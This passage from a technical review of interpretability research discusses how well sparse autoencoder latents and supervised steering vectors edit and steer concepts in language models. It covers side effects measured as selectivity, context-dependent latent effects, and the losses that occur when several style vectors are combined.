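- **Reconstruction:** Standard ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task preserved most of the model's preference for the correct name. SAEs trained on ordinary web text did not.
- **Editing:** The SAE edits could remove one latent and add one, as the supervised edits do. Standard SAEs were much less accurate than the supervised dictionary, but newer designs, especially TopK, came close to it.
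- **Interpretability:** Many latents matched a name, an order or a combination of these with an F1 score above 0.8. The supervised vectors match their attributes perfectly by construction.

An SAE could pass the editing test by having one latent for a whole sentence type, such as "Mary once, John twice, Mary first". Swapping that latent would change the intended name but also replace everything else. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. The best SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary on this measure too.

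TopK SAEs came close, but they relied heavily on prior knowledge of the task. Makelov and colleagues trained them on the task's own sentences and set them to three active latents, the same as the number of attributes. For the most successful edits, they also chose latents by comparing the original activation with the activation for the desired answer. Choosing latents by how well they matched the labels gave somewhat worse results. SAEs can therefore learn editable directions for a narrow task, but the study gives little reason to expect this from a general SAE.

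### Does steering one concept disturb others?

Suppose the steering vector and a concept's readout vector both have length 1, and the cosine between them is c. Adding s times the steering vector shifts the concept's readout by s·c. At the width of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.021 in absolute value. If concept directions were random, steering would shift an unrelated concept's readout by only about 2% as much as the intended one.

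Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured such side effects with sentences generated from a grammar. Each sentence had labels for the concepts of voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers could control how strongly two concepts correlated in the data used to train SAEs and probes.

The probes clearly beat the SAEs at detecting concepts and kept performing well until the correlation exceeded about 0.5. Most SAE latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over at least ten latents. By these measures, the latents seemed to separate the concepts well.

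Steering gave different results. The four concepts have 11 values in total, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment". For each value, Mueller and colleagues selected the latent with the greatest estimated effect on it and set that latent to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes in the final layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended value's log-odds divided by the sum of the changes for all values of the other concepts.

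In Gemma 2 2B, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.32, depending on the SAE design and the correlation. On average, eight values belong to other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means each of them changed about half as much as the intended value. This side effect is about 24 times the one predicted for random directions (our arithmetic). The comparison is rough, because the log-odds of different concepts may have different scales. The best latents had a selectivity above 1, so some concepts were much easier to steer separately.

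The side effects could come from overlap between the concepts' directions, from later layers that turn a change in one concept into changes in others, or from steering so strongly that the model leaves its normal range. Correlated training data doesn't explain them, since selectivity with ReLU SAEs in Gemma 2 2B was 0.25 whether the correlation was 0.1 or 0.9. Each probe performed at chance on the other concepts, so the probes weren't mixing up the concepts either.

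Mueller and colleagues used probes to detect concepts and measure changes, but steered only with latents, so their results don't show whether supervised vectors have smaller side effects.

They also steered with two latents at once and found that the effects almost exactly added up. The sum of the separate effects explained 93% to 100% of the variance in the combined effect. They conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces. But additivity doesn't require this. If a readout is linear, then

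b·(v_1 + v_2) = b·v_1 + b·v_2

for any two vectors, even if they are nearly parallel. The result is better evidence that the network responds almost linearly to these changes. If so, researchers can predict the side effects of a combination by measuring each vector separately.

### Why one vector can have different effects

The effect of a latent can also depend on the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from activations in many contexts and recorded how the model's next-token scores changed. In all three SAE designs they used on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction.

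Latents related to facts, such as the country a city is in, had more orderly effects, though these usually varied along several directions. Latents involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt had much more scattered effects. The scatter makes sense for copying, because the correct output depends on what the model has to copy. A latent can therefore be easy to interpret and important to the model without being a reliable steering vector.

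Supervised vectors have a similar problem when a concept's direction varies between contexts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes attempts to fix this by changing how a single vector is computed. Weighting the prompts differently barely changed the vector or its effect. Using the main direction of variation between questions made steering much worse, because that direction was nearly orthogonal to the concept.

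Steering a whole subspace may work better for such concepts. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) tests matrices that adjust the activation along several directions by different amounts. In Gemma 2 2B, the matrices had win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for added vectors. The advantage was largest where a concept took up several dimensions and disappeared where one direction was enough. The matrices also had two settings to tune instead of one, which may explain part of their advantage.

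### Adding several vectors at once

If we add n vectors of length s, a concept's readout shifts by s times the sum of its cosines with them. Suppose all these cosines have size c and random signs. The shifts then partly cancel out, and their sum has a typical size of

s·c·√n

If n other vectors all push a concept's readout in the same direction, they shift it by s·c·n, where s is the intended shift for each concept and c is the typical size of the cosine between two directions. For random directions at a width of 4,096, c is about 0.016, and the signs are mixed, so the shifts partly cancel. When we steer four concepts together, the other three vectors would typically change each concept's readout by 2.7% of the intended shift. Interference would reach half of the intended shift with about 1,000 vectors, or with just four if the cosines were 0.3 (our arithmetic).

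Experiments show much larger losses. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, computed difference-in-means vectors for 36 writing styles, such as formal language, emojis or rhyme. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that expressed the style most strongly while keeping the text coherent. They then combined vectors in several ways. The table shows the results for two styles at once, on scales from 0 to 100. Used alone, the vectors had average expression scores of about 76 in Qwen2.5 7B and 72 in Llama 3.1 8B.

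| Method of combining two vectors | Qwen: expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

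Expression fell by 16 to 40 points with every method. Random interference can't explain this, because it would strengthen a style about as often as weaken it. Removing the overlap between the vectors didn't prevent the loss.

A limit on the total amount of steering would explain the results better. Subbiah and colleagues had already tuned each vector to be about as strong as the model could tolerate. The sum of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is 1.41 times as long as either one, so adding both at full strength exceeds the limit, and coherence falls. To keep the total length constant, we would have to reduce each of n vectors to 1/√n of its strength, which is 71% for two vectors and 50% for four. This loss of strength would occur even if the concepts didn't interfere.

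Averaging n vectors reduces each one further, to 1/n of its strength. If the vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n. This accounts for another result from Subbiah and colleagues, who steered with up to four styles while the models wrote summaries and emails. When they averaged vectors of equal length, coherence rose as they added styles, but expression of the styles fell. With four styles, most methods of combining vectors produced no measurable expression.

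For these averages, Subbiah and colleagues fixed the overall strength at twice the average length of a steering vector, so each style got about one average length with two styles and half that with four. When they tuned single vectors, their initial search ran from one to five lengths (our arithmetic). Much of the loss with four styles could therefore come from weak steering rather than interference. They suggest increasing the strength as the number of styles grows, but didn't test this. Their tests also don't separate the effect of adding vectors from the effect of changing the task, which had already weakened many styles with a single vector.

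Removing the overlap between two vectors can create interference. In the cat-and-happy example, the part of the happy vector (0.6, 0.8) orthogonal to the cat vector (1, 0) is (0, 0.8). Adding it raises the happy readout by 1, as before, but also lowers the cat readout by 0.6. Adding the original vectors caused no interference because the readout vectors already corrected for the overlap. Orthogonal steering vectors avoid interference only if the network reads each concept along its own representation vector.

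One style often dominated the other. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the dominant trait changed from layer to layer, and attributes this kind of imbalance to differences in vector length, since the longest vector contributes most to a sum. But in Subbiah and colleagues' tests, the imbalance was more noticeable when all vectors had the same length, probably because some styles need more steering than others. Instead of adding the vectors, *ORBIT* proposes rotating the activation towards several traits together, which keeps the activation's length constant.

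An SAE may spread a concept over ten or more latents, but steering with all of them doesn't necessarily produce more of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares methods that rank latents by relevance and steer with the top k. On three tasks, every method's success levelled off or fell beyond some k, because the additional latents had little effect or worked against the concept.
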